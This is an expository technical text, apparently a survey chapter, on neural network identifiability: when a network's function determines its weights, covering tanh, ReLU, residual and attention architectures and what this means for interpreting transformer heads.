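The slope still gives only the product $ab$. The settings $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ both have a slope of 6, but their cubic coefficients are −8 and −2. The ratio of the cubic coefficient to the slope is $-a^2/3$, so the data determine $a$ up to its sign. The only other setting that fits the same data as $(2,3)$ is $(-2,-3)$, which gives the same function because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh z$. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) uses a calculation like this one to motivate a theorem about much larger networks.

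### One hidden layer

Consider a network with one input and $h$ hidden tanh neurons:

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^h v_i \tanh(w_i x + c_i).$$

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal networks of this kind compute the same function, renumbering neurons and flipping their signs can turn one into the other. Flipping a neuron's sign means negating $v_i$, $w_i$ and $c_i$ together. With three hidden neurons there are $3! = 6$ orders and $2^3 = 8$ sign patterns, so exactly 48 weight settings compute the same function. These settings are isolated points, so the weights are locally identifiable, and they are unique up to neuron order and sign.

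"Minimal" means that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the four ways in which a network can fail to be minimal, or be *reducible*:

- a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so nothing depends on it;
- a neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so it only adds a constant;
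- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

The proof extends the function to complex inputs. Because tanh is analytic, two networks that agree on any interval of real inputs, however short, also agree on complex ones. Tanh becomes infinite at $\pm i\pi/2$, $\pm 3i\pi/2$ and so on, so each neuron has a column of such points, called poles, in the complex plane. The neuron $2\tanh(3x-6)$, for example, has its poles directly above and below $x=2$, the nearest at a height of $\pi/6$. The position of the column gives $c/w = -2$, and the height gives $|w| = 3$. Near each pole the function grows like $(v/w)/(x - \text{pole})$, which gives $v/w = 2/3$. Only the sign of $w$ is undetermined, and changing it also changes the signs of $v$ and $c$.

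If several neurons share a column, the one with the largest $|w|$ has a pole closer to the real axis than the others do, so one can identify that neuron, subtract it and repeat. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) show in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* that this pole can cancel only if two neurons have the same $|w|$ and the same $c/w$, which is what the last two conditions on the list describe.

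In a reducible network, two neurons may have the same incoming weight and bias. The function then depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so a whole line of weight settings gives the same function. Farrugia-Roberts proved that the complete fibre of a reducible network, meaning all the settings that compute its function, is connected. Any setting can be reached from any other in straight steps without changing the function. If at least half the neurons are redundant, seven steps are always enough.

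If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, one can change its incoming weight and bias to match those of neuron 1 without affecting the network's output. One can then gradually transfer neuron 1's outgoing weight to this spare neuron, which makes neuron 1 the new spare. Such steps let neurons trade places through continuous changes in the weights, whereas in a minimal network they can trade places only by a jump.

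### Recurrent and deep networks

Albertini and Sontag extended the result to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another:

$$\dot x = \sigma(Ax + Bu), \qquad y = Cx.$$

Without $\sigma$ this is the linear state-space model from the previous section, where any invertible change of coordinates $T$ leaves the input-output behaviour unchanged. With $\sigma$, which acts on each neuron separately, a change of coordinates must give the same result whether it is applied before or after $\sigma$. Mixing two neurons before applying tanh is not the same as mixing them afterwards, so only reorderings and sign flips preserve the behaviour. The behaviour of a network with 100 neurons, one input and one output therefore determines all 10,200 weights, apart from the order and signs of its neurons, whereas the behaviour of a linear system of the same size determines only 200 combinations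 of them.

Albertini and Sontag assume that the network starts at rest, that $\sigma(0)=0$, and that $\sigma$ has a nonzero slope, no quadratic term, and some nonzero higher derivative at zero. The weights must also lie outside the solution set of certain polynomial equations. If $\sigma$ is not odd, the ambiguity from sign flips disappears too. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* they consider both discrete-time and continuous-time networks.

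Charles Fefferman published a uniqueness theorem for feed-forward tanh networks with many layers in 1994. Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof, which again uses poles, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to a second-layer neuron grows so large that it passes through infinitely many of the values at which tanh is infinite. The poles of the second layer therefore crowd around every pole of the first, and those of the third crowd around every pole of the second. Repeatedly keeping only the points around which others crowd removes one layer at a time, and the number of rounds before nothing is left is the network's depth. The pattern of crowding gives the number of neurons in each layer and then their weights, so in this case the function determines the architecture too.

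Fefferman's result requires that no bias or weight be zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. If a neuron connects to two neurons in the next layer, the ratio of those two weights also may not equal any fraction with a denominator up to $100D^2$, where $D$ is the number of neurons in that next layer. These conditions exclude only a set of measure zero. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, point out that practitioners would hardly call them generic, because they rule out any network with a missing connection or a zero bias.

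Their 2020 paper removed these conditions for tanh. It covers any feed-forward wiring, including connections that skip layers. Every neuron must have a path to the output, and no two neurons that receive the same inputs may have identical or opposite incoming weights and biases. If two such networks compute the same function, they differ only in how their neurons are numbered and in sign flips.

To prove this, Vlačić and Bölcskei reduced the question to one about networks that output zero. If two different networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger network whose output is always zero. Uniqueness then depends on whether a nontrivial irreducible network can output zero everywhere. Tanh networks of this kind cannot, because they always have poles.

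Other activation functions allow it. The clipped ReLU, $\rho(t) = \min\{1,\max\{0,t\}\}$, satisfies

$$\rho(t) = \tfrac12\rho(2t) + \tfrac12\rho(2t-1).$$

One can therefore replace a neuron with two different ones, replace one of those with two more, and repeat this indefinitely. None of the resulting neurons duplicates another, so checking for duplicates would not reveal the redundancy.

Yet Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) constructed activation functions arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU for which networks without duplicate neurons are unique. An arbitrarily small change to the activation function can therefore change whether uniqueness holds. Exact uniqueness for one activation function is weak evidence about a similar one, and it does not guarantee that anyone could tell the rival networks apart in practice.

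### Exciting the sources and measuring the sinks

Vanelli and Hendrickx (2024), in *Local identifiability of networks with nonlinear node dynamics*, treat the problem as system identification. Each node applies a known function $f$ to a weighted sum of its neighbours' previous values. The experimenter knows which nodes are connected and tries to recover the weights by adding a signal at some nodes and measuring others. The nodes have no biases, and $f$ is an analytic function with $f(0)=0$, such as tanh or the activation function GELU.

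The theorem groups together nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows. A group with no arrows coming in from outside is a source component, and a group with no arrows going out is a sink component. Vanelli and Hendrickx proved that, for almost all such $f$, the weights are generically locally identifiable if and only if the experimenter excites at least one node in every source component and measures at least one in every sink component. In an ordinary layered network, this means exciting the inputs and measuring the outputs. In a linear network, by contrast, the experimenter has to excite or measure every node.

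The "only if" half is easy to prove. If no node in a source component is excited, all its nodes stay at zero, so its weights don't affect the data. The weights of a sink component with no measured node don't affect the data either.

For the other half, Vanelli and Hendrickx expand the output as a power series in the input. Because $f(0)=0$ and there are no biases, each coefficient of this series is a polynomial in the weights and finitely many coefficients of $f$. The weights are locally unique if a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank. For polynomials this happens either almost everywhere or nowhere, so one example with full rank proves local uniqueness in almost all cases. They use $f(x)=e^x-1$ as the example because nested exponentials grow at such different rates that one can recover the weights in turn, starting with the path that dominates for large inputs.

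A chain of two nodes, $f(w_2 f(w_1x))$, shows why the result holds only for almost all $f$. If $f(x)=x^2$, the output is $w_2^2w_1^4x^4$, and dividing $w_1$ by $\gamma$ while multiplying $w_2$ by $\gamma^2$ leaves the output unchanged. If $f(x)=x+x^2$, the coefficients of $x^3$ and $x^4$ are $2w_2^2w_1^3$ and $w_2^2w_1^4$. Their ratio gives $w_1$, and the coefficient of $x$, $w_1w_2$, then gives $w_2$.

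Because the theorem holds only "locally", it does not rule out more distant weights that give the same function. Renumbering the neurons always produces some, and unlike Sussmann's theorem, this one does not show that renumberings and sign flips are the only ways to do so. The theorem also holds only "generically", so it does not cover exceptional weights. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, for example, the data again determine only the sum of their outgoing weights. Vanelli and Hendrickx note that a network that is larger than necessary can copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero. Those settings have measure zero, but they are the ones that matter to someone who does not know the wiring.

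The theorem also holds for almost all functions $f$ but doesn't establish whether any particular function is among them, so Vanelli and Hendrickx tested several numerically. They drew 100 random sets of weights and computed the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives, which is zero when some small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the output. In a four-node network, this value was positive for tanh, GELU and $x+x^2$, but zero for $x$ and $x^2$. In layered networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 20 neurons, it was zero for $x+x^2$ too. The values for tanh and GELU remained positive but fell towards $10^{-12}$ as the networks grew wider. With values that small, the weights are identifiable in theory, but tiny measurement errors would make some of them impossible to recover.

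### ReLU networks

These theorems don't cover the ReLU function, $\max\{0,z\}$, because it has a corner at zero. ReLU networks also have an extra symmetry, since multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's input-output function unchanged. Researchers therefore call a ReLU network identifiable if this function determines its weights up to renumbering of neurons and this rescaling.

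Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that a ReLU network has an open set of identifiable parameter settings if its input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two. However, an open set can be a small part of the parameter space. They also constructed an open set of settings that are minimal, meaning they have no unnecessary neurons, but that each compute the same function as a continuous family of other settings. Minimality is therefore not enough for uniqueness in deep ReLU networks, although it is in tanh networks with one hidden layer. A randomly chosen setting of a deep ReLU network can be identifiable or not.

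Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found an exact test for networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the signs of the weights and biases entering the second hidden layer decide the matter. For generic settings, uniqueness fails in exactly three situations:

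- A second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It never switches on, so its exact weights are irrelevant.
- A second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always on and acts linearly, so its bias can trade off against the bias of the next layer.
- One first-layer neuron has positive weights to every second-layer neuron, and all other weights and biases entering the second layer are negative. The second layer then hides the point at which this first-layer neuron switches on.

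In a chain of two neurons, the first can switch on without changing the output. For example, the function $\max\{0, \max\{0,x\}-1\}$ is zero up to $x=1$ and then rises. The inner neuron switches on at $x=0$, but this doesn't affect the output there because the outer neuron is still off. We can make the inner neuron switch on at $x=0.5$ instead and change the outer bias from −1 to −0.5 without changing the function.

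Gegenfurtner and colleagues also bounded the share of settings that are identifiable, measured by volume in a ball around zero. The share lies between 37.5% and 77% with two neurons in each hidden layer, and between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten. These figures apply to weights with random signs, and training need not keep the signs random.

Checking each pair of adjacent layers is enough to establish uniqueness for some deep networks with polynomial activations, but not for ReLU networks in general. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that there are ReLU networks with three consecutive layers $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ in which $f_2\circ f_1$ and $f_3\circ f_2$ are both identifiable but $f_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1$ is not.

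Layers of one neuron each are enough to see how this can happen. Let

$$f_1(x)=\max\{0,x\}, \qquad f_2(y)=\max\{0,y+1\}, \qquad f_3(z)=\max\{0,z+1\}.$$

The first pair of layers computes $\max\{0,x\}+1$, whose constant value for $x\le 0$ is the bias in $f_2$. The second pair computes $\max\{0,y+1\}+1$, whose constant value for $y\le -1$ is the bias in $f_3$ and whose corner at $y=-1$ determines the bias in $f_2$. All three layers together compute $\max\{0,x\}+2$, which depends only on the sum of the two biases, so biases of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same function as 1 and 1. An experimenter who tests the second pair alone can find the corner at $y=-1$ by feeding in negative numbers, but inside the full network the first layer never outputs a negative number.

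When researchers reverse-engineer a network layer by layer, each step can have a unique answer under its own test even when the behaviour of the whole network allows other answers.

### Polynomial residual networks

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as the residual stream does in a transformer, can remove symmetries. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, studied networks of constant width in which

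$$f_\ell(x) = \sigma(W_\ell f_{\ell-1}(x)+b_\ell) + f_{\ell-1}(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a polynomial. If $\sigma$ has degree five or more and generic coefficients, almost every setting of the weights is the only one that produces its function. Not even renumbering is possible. Neuron 3 adds its output to coordinate 3 of the stream, so moving it elsewhere would change the sum.

The proof compares polynomial degrees. Suppose the input to the last layer's activation $\sigma$ is a polynomial $p$ of degree $R$, and the skip connection adds another polynomial of degree at most $R$. If a second network computing the same function had a different $p$, applying $\sigma$ would produce a difference of degree greater than $R$, which the skip connection could not cancel. The two networks must therefore have the same last layer and the same inputs to it, and the same argument then applies to the layer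 before.

For comparable networks without skip connections, the best known proof requires a degree of at least $10d^2-9d+4$, where $d$ is the width, which is 914 at width 10. Dahlgren and colleagues require only degree five at any width or depth.

They argue that polynomial networks of high degree should reflect general ones, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The clipped-ReLU example is a reason for caution, because an arbitrarily close approximation did not preserve uniqueness there. Uniqueness also depends on the architecture. A transformer's MLP block has a second matrix between its neurons and the residual stream, so one can still renumber the neurons by reordering that matrix's columns.

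### Trained networks

Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour reducible settings, even though they have measure zero, because they are simpler. For example, many training methods penalise large weights, and the penalty on an unneeded neuron is smallest when all its weights are zero. This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often trained networks are exactly reducible. But even a network that is only close to a reducible one causes practical problems, because large changes to some of its weights barely affect the output.

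The theorems also assume that the networks agree on a continuum of inputs. For tanh networks, any interval is enough. A ReLU network can have a corner anywhere, so agreement on one region gives no information about corners elsewhere. Vlačić and Bölcskei stress that they assume the function is known on its whole domain, and that agreement on just part of it, such as a finite training set, can only enlarge the set of networks that match.

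Finitely many inputs are sometimes enough if we know the architecture. For $y=b\tanh(ax)$, the outputs at $x=1$ and $x=2$ have the ratio $2/(1+\tanh^2 a)$, which determines $a$ up to sign and then $b$. But if we have tested $N$ inputs and do not know the number of neurons, we can add $N+1$ tanh neurons, none of them constant and no two identical or opposite. Requiring their combined output to be zero at every tested input gives $N$ linear equations in $N+1$ outgoing weights, so there is a solution in which some weights are nonzero. By the pole argument, the combined output is then nonzero at some other input, so adding these neurons changes the network's function without changing its output at the tested inputs.

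Researchers see such variety in practice. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compares the behaviour, internal dynamics and weights of networks trained on the same tasks. According to the Kempner Institute's account of the study, more complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. Networks can therefore have similar internal dynamics without having similar weights.

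### Modular addition

Modular addition is the best-known finite task with several reported solutions. The task is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, each from $0$ to $p-1$, and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. With $p=59$ there are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible input pairs, and a small network can learn the correct answer for all of them.

Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), described two algorithms in trained networks. Both represent a number $a$ as a point on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. The "clock" algorithm multiplies coordinates in order to add the two angles, and then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

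$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

The "pizza" algorithm instead averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\omega(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(\omega(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling the angle of the midpoint recovers $\omega(a+b)$, and the score becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

When $p$ is an odd prime and $k$ is not a multiple of $p$, the factor in front is never zero. Both scores then peak at the correct $c$ for every question, so the two algorithms always give the same answers.

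The clock and pizza algorithms produce different scores. With $p=59$ and $k=1$, the extra factor in the pizza score is 1 when $a=b$ and about 0.027 when they differ by 29. Trained networks combine several values of $k$, so when the factor is small for one value, it can be larger for another. The chosen answers alone cannot distinguish the algorithms, but checking whether the scores depend on $a-b$ can. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to help classify networks. They associated the pizza algorithm with attention fixed to be uniform, which averages its inputs, and the clock algorithm with ordinary attention. They also found intermediate cases.

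Later work disputes that these are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that MLPs and transformers all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. On this account, each group of neurons with the same $k$ narrows down the answer, and the groups together determine it. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats each such group as one object instead of interpreting neurons individually, and concludes that networks with uniform and with trainable attention learn equivalent representations.

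The clock and pizza formulas still produce different scores, so the networks compute different functions. The equivalence holds between coarser descriptions that leave out how strongly the score depends on $a-b$. Predicting a network's margin of confidence on a particular question requires that detail, but explaining how it reaches the correct remainder may not.

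## Do those results hold for transformers and state-space models?

The uniqueness theorems for plain networks rely on a nonlinear function between each pair of weight matrices. An attention head contains two pairs of matrices that multiply each other directly, so, as in a linear network, its weights can change in some ways without changing the function it computes. Mathematicians know exactly how much freedom this leaves in a single attention layer, but they have only partial answers for a whole transformer.

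### The symmetries of one attention layer

We have already seen that one can insert an invertible matrix between a head's value and output matrices without changing anything downstream. The query and key matrices have the same freedom. Let $d$ be the width of the stream and $d_h$ the smaller dimension of the head, so that $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are $d_h\times d$ matrices and $W_O$ is $d\times d_h$. For any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrices $S$ and $T$, we can make the replacements

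$$W_Q\to SW_Q,\quad W_K\to (S^{\top})^{-1}W_K,\quad W_V\to TW_V,\quad W_O\to W_OT^{-1}.$$

These transformations leave the query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the value-output product $W_OW_V$ unchanged. We can also renumber the heads, because the layer adds their outputs together.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that a multi-head attention layer has no other symmetries if both products in every head have full rank $d_h$ and no two heads share a query-key product. If two such layers give the same output on all vector sequences of every length, the replacements above and a renumbering of heads turn one into the other. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call a set of symmetries *complete* in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* when it connects all members of every fibre in this way.

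The proof begins like Vlačić and Bölcskei's for tanh networks, by subtracting one layer from the other. The result is a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. Attention weights are ratios of exponentials, and exponentials with different exponents cannot cancel. Heads with distinct query-key products can therefore sum to zero only if each has a value-output product of zero, which the rank condition rules out. So every head in one layer must share its query-key product with a head in the other, and the two can cancel only if their value-output products also match. Two full-rank factorisations of the same matrix differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives $S$ and $T$.

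If two heads in a layer have the same query-key product, they always attend to the same positions. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) notes that the output then depends only on the sum of what the two heads pass on. One head could do all the copying, each could do half, or each could add something that the other removes, all with the same output.

GPT-2 small has 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer and a stream of width 768. The matrices $S$ and $T$ have $64^2$ entries each, so the layer has

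$$12\cdot 2\cdot 64^2 = 98{,}304$$

free dimensions among its $4\cdot 768^2 = 2{,}359{,}296$ attention weights, or about 4.2%. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, derives the general fraction, which is $1/(2H)$ for $H$ heads of dimension $d/H$. A single head of full width would leave half of the weights undetermined.

This count covers only the weight matrices. GPT-2 also adds a bias to each query, key and value. Morrow shows that the key bias never affects the output, because it adds the same amount to every score within a softmax. The value biases only add a constant to the layer's output, which the output bias could supply instead. The key and value biases therefore add another 1,536 parameters per layer that the model's behaviour cannot determine.

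Normalisation adds more freedom. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates from each stream vector before attention. Once we merge the normalisation's scaling weights into the next matrices, adding the same number to every entry in a row of $W_V$ doesn't change the layer's output, because the entries of the incoming vector sum to zero. The single-layer theorem doesn't include this freedom because it assumes an experimenter can feed in any vectors.

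### Rotary position encoding

Attention does not itself account for word order, so a transformer needs to encode position separately. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, point out that this encoding only shifts the attention layer's inputs and does not change the layer's symmetries.

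Many recent models use rotary position encoding instead. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. The score between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

$$x_m^\top W_Q^\top R_{n-m} W_K x_n,$$

where $R_{n-m}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The matrix $S$ now cancels only if $S^\top$ commutes with $R_{n-m}$ for every distance. Such a matrix cannot mix pairs that turn at different speeds, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. This leaves two free numbers per pair, so the freedom in each head's query-key weights shrinks from $d_h^2$ dimensions to $d_h$.

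Tran, Bui and colleagues proved that no other freedom remains. They assume that the four matrices have full rank, that no query-key product is zero at any distance, and that no two heads have the same products at all distances. The rotation does not affect the value and output matrices, which keep their $d_h^2$ free dimensions. With rotary encoding, a layer the size of GPT-2 small's would have $12\cdot(64+4{,}096)=49{,}920$ free dimensions, or about 2.1% of its attention weights.

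In some models, several heads also share one key matrix, which forces those heads to use the same $S$. Morrow calculates the effect for the dimensions of Llama-2-70B, where 64 heads of dimension 128 share eight key matrices. Sharing cuts the query-key freedom in each layer from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072, and rotary encoding cuts it further to 1,024.

### What an explanation of a head can refer to

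Suppose a researcher finds that coordinate 17 of a head's query vector is large on plural nouns. In a model like GPT-2, a different choice of $S$ would mix that coordinate with the other 63 and leave every output the same, so the finding describes one of infinitely many equivalent sets of weights. A finding that the head attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence concerns $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the same in all of them. The query-key and value-output products are therefore candidates for explanation, but individual query, key and value coordinates are not. Elhage and colleagues had already chosen these products as the basic units of a head, and the theorem gives a reason for that choice.

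Rotary encoding allows a slightly finer description, because one can say how much of an attention score comes from a particular pair of coordinates, such as a slowly turning pair whose contribution barely changes with distance. The individual coordinates within a pair are still arbitrary.

Even the entries of the products depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. As in a transformer without normalisation, we can rotate the whole stream in a model that uses RMSNorm without changing its output, once we merge the normalisation's scaling weights into the next matrices. This works because RMSNorm divides each vector by its overall size without subtracting the average. For a stream of width 768, the set of these rotations has 294,528 dimensions. The scores between actual token vectors do not change, because the vectors rotate along with the matrices.

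Morrow's training experiments suggest that the arbitrary part of the weights comes partly from initialisation. Under idealised gradient descent, the difference $W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top$ never changes, so the initial weights determine it. Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare and found that plain gradient descent kept the size of this difference nearly constant, while AdamW, a more common training method, did not. Resetting the query and key weights every 200 steps to a balanced form with the same product did not change AdamW's overall loss.

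Tran, Bui and colleagues tested the symmetries on larger trained models. They took six-layer image and text classifiers, re-initialised the first attention layer, and trained only that layer from several random seeds. They then interpolated linearly between pairs of trained weights and measured how much the loss rose along the way. Matching the heads alone left, on average, 62% to 91% of the original rise, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also aligning the coordinates inside each head left 7% to 12%.

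So most of the apparent distance between these trained layers came from a difference in coordinates. The layers may still compute different functions, since a low-loss path can also connect two different functions. When the researchers retrained entire models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, the loss still rose substantially along the path between them after alignment. Those models may have learned different mechanisms, or the alignment may have missed some symmetries. Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no work that lists all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

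### Recovering the heads from outputs

Kim and Kim go beyond uniqueness and give a procedure for recovering a layer's products from its outputs. The experimenter can input any real-valued vectors and sees one number computed from the output at the last position. The vector $v_h$ converts a token into head $h$'s contribution to that number, and $W_h$ is the matrix in that head's scores, so a token $x$ has score $x^\top W_h q$ when $q$ is the last token.

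The experimenter feeds in one copy of $q+u$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$, and subtracts the output for $q$ alone. The result is

$$R(m)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{c_h r_h}{m+r_h},\qquad r_h=e^{u^\top W_h q},\quad c_h=u^\top v_h.$$

As $m$ grows, the extra copies of $q$ draw attention away from the unusual token, and how quickly that token's influence fades determines each head's score. Suppose there is one head, with $R(1)=2$ and $R(2)=1.5$. Then $2(1+r)=1.5(2+r)$, so $r=2$ and $c=3$. With $H$ heads, $2H$ values of $m$ determine every $r_h$ and $c_h$, because $R$ is a ratio of polynomials with a pole at each $-r_h$. Sussmann's theorem identified tanh neurons by their poles in much the same way.

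The experimenter repeats this for other choices of $u$ and $q$, and uses sums of these vectors to work out which values belong to the same head. The procedure needs exactly $4Hd^2-2H+1$ inputs. For a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, that is 28,311,529 sequences of at most 25 vectors. The procedure recovers every pair $(W_h,v_h)$ up to the order of the heads, after merging any heads with the same $W_h$ and dropping those that cancel.

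The result also applies to a single layer with a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position can still attend to every position, so the mask doesn't change its output. Position encoding is a bigger obstacle, because copies of $q$ at different positions would no longer be identical. The method also needs exact outputs. Kim and Kim bound the error in the recovered weights by a constant times the error in the outputs, but the constant depends on the layer, and their two-head example shows that it can be arbitrarily large.

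The method extends to a one-layer transformer in which a ReLU network without biases follows attention. Replacing every input vector $x$ with $-x$ leaves the attention scores unchanged, since each score multiplies two inputs together, but reverses the sign of the attention output. Because $\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,-z\}=z$, subtracting one final output from the other removes the effect of the ReLU and leaves a linear function of the attention output, which isolates the heads. Under further conditions, the method can then construct a transformer that computes the same function.

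### Stacking attention layers

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn proved an identifiability result for deep single-head attention without softmax and conjectured that a similar one holds with softmax. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026), Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues described the identifiability of deep nonlinear attention as an open problem. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (October 2026), Konda proved the conjecture for a class of functions that includes softmax.

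Konda's model is a stack of $D$ attention layers with one head each. A layer with score matrix $M$ replaces every token vector with a weighted average of all $n$ token vectors:

$$S_M(X)_a=\frac{\sum_b e^{x_a^\top M x_b}\,x_b}{\sum_b e^{x_a^\top M x_b}}.$$

The formula has no value matrix because applying a linear map to an average gives the same result as averaging the mapped vectors. We can therefore move all the value matrices to the end of the stack, provided we rewrite each layer's score matrix in the coordinates of the original input. The whole network becomes

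$$F = L\, S_{M_D}\circ\cdots\circ S_{M_1},$$

where $L$ is the product of all the value matrices.

The theorem assumes that $L$ is nonzero and that $M_i+M_i^\top$ is nonzero for every layer before the last. Almost all weights satisfy these conditions. The input-output function then determines $L$ and every $M_i$ uniquely, even if it is known only for inputs close to zero. It does not determine how each score matrix splits into queries and keys, or which coordinates the network uses between layers. So one can recover which input features make layer 3 attend to a token, but not the form in which layer 2 passes those features on.

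Two tokens are enough to see how the proof works. Let them be $m+\varepsilon z$ and $m-\varepsilon z$, with $\varepsilon$ small. After one layer, their average has moved from $m$ to approximately

$$m+\varepsilon^2 z\,(m^\top M z),$$

and each token lies at a distance from the average of approximately

$$\varepsilon^3 z\,(z^\top M z).$$

The tokens are now much closer together, so the next layer moves their average much less. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the terms in brackets are about one, the separation falls from 0.1 to $10^{-3}$, then $10^{-9}$, then $10^{-27}$. The first three layers move the average by about $10^{-2}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-18}$. With perfect data, we can use the largest effect to find $M_1$, subtract everything the first layer does, use the largest remaining effect to find $M_2$, and so on.

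With real data this soon becomes impossible. Konda computed how sensitive the outputs of a small three-layer network were to changes in each direction of its 96-dimensional weight space. Changes in 44 directions had no effect on the function. The other 52 did have an effect, but when the query and key weights were small, only 40 of them were detectable in double-precision arithmetic. The remaining 12 looked like symmetries, although the theorem shows that they are not. Konda also tested the recovery of a single last-layer weight from noisy outputs, with everything else known. Raising the noise from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$ increased the typical relative error in that weight from 0.5% to 131%.

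Uniqueness can also fail completely. If a layer's score matrix is zero, the layer attends equally to every token, so all the token vectors become identical. Later layers then average identical vectors, and their scores make no difference. For inputs of exactly two tokens, the same happens whenever $M^\top=-M$, since $z^\top M z$ is then always zero. Testing such a network's outputs cannot determine its later score matrices, or even whether they are zero.

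### How far Konda's theorem is from a real transformer

Konda's stack has only one attention head per layer and no residual connections, MLP blocks, causal mask or position encoding. The word "normalized" in the title means that the attention weights sum to one, not that the stream is rescaled. The stack's inputs are arbitrary real vectors, whereas a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

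Residual connections affect the proof most directly. They carry each token's own vector forward, so the separation between the two tokens stays close to $\varepsilon$ instead of shrinking to $\varepsilon^3$. Later layers then have effects of about the same size as earlier ones. This should make the later layers' effects easier to detect, but the proof relies on the difference in size to tell the layers apart.

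Shahverdi and colleagues argue that skip connections reduce identifiability, because a block can be idle, adding nothing to the residual stream, which reduces the network's effective depth. If block 5 is idle and block 6 is active, for instance, we can swap their weights without changing the function. Dahlgren and colleagues, by contrast, found that skip connections made polynomial networks more identifiable. The two findings are compatible because an idle block requires some weights to be exactly zero, while the result for polynomial networks holds for almost all choices of weights. Which finding is more relevant to a trained transformer depends on how close its blocks come to being idle.

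Tran, Vo and colleagues list a group of symmetries for a full transformer block, including its MLP and normalisation, but do not prove that the group is complete.

### How many inputs are enough?

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that covers many more architectures but answers a weaker question. The result applies to any family of networks with $q$ parameters whose output is an analytic function of the input and the parameters together, including transformers with analytic activation functions. For almost any choice of $2q+1$ inputs, two networks in the family that agree on those inputs agree on all inputs. For a model with 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 small, $2q+1$ is about 248 million.

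The theorem determines the function but leaves the weights as ambiguous as before. It holds for almost any choice of real-valued inputs, but sequences of vocabulary tokens form a negligible subset of those, so the guarantee may fail for every set of ordinary prompts. It does not extend to ReLU networks, because for any finite set of test points on a line, three ReLU neurons can produce a narrow spike between them that is zero at every test point.

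Recording the layers' outputs greatly reduces the number of inputs required. For an MLP with an invertible activation function $\sigma$, each layer satisfies

$$\sigma^{-1}(x_i)=W_ix_{i-1}+b_i,$$

where $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ are the recorded values before and after the layer. These are linear equations in the weights. If $\sigma$ is also analytic and not a polynomial, one more input than the width of the widest layer is generally enough to solve them. The recordings even remove the freedom to renumber neurons, because they show which neuron produced which value.

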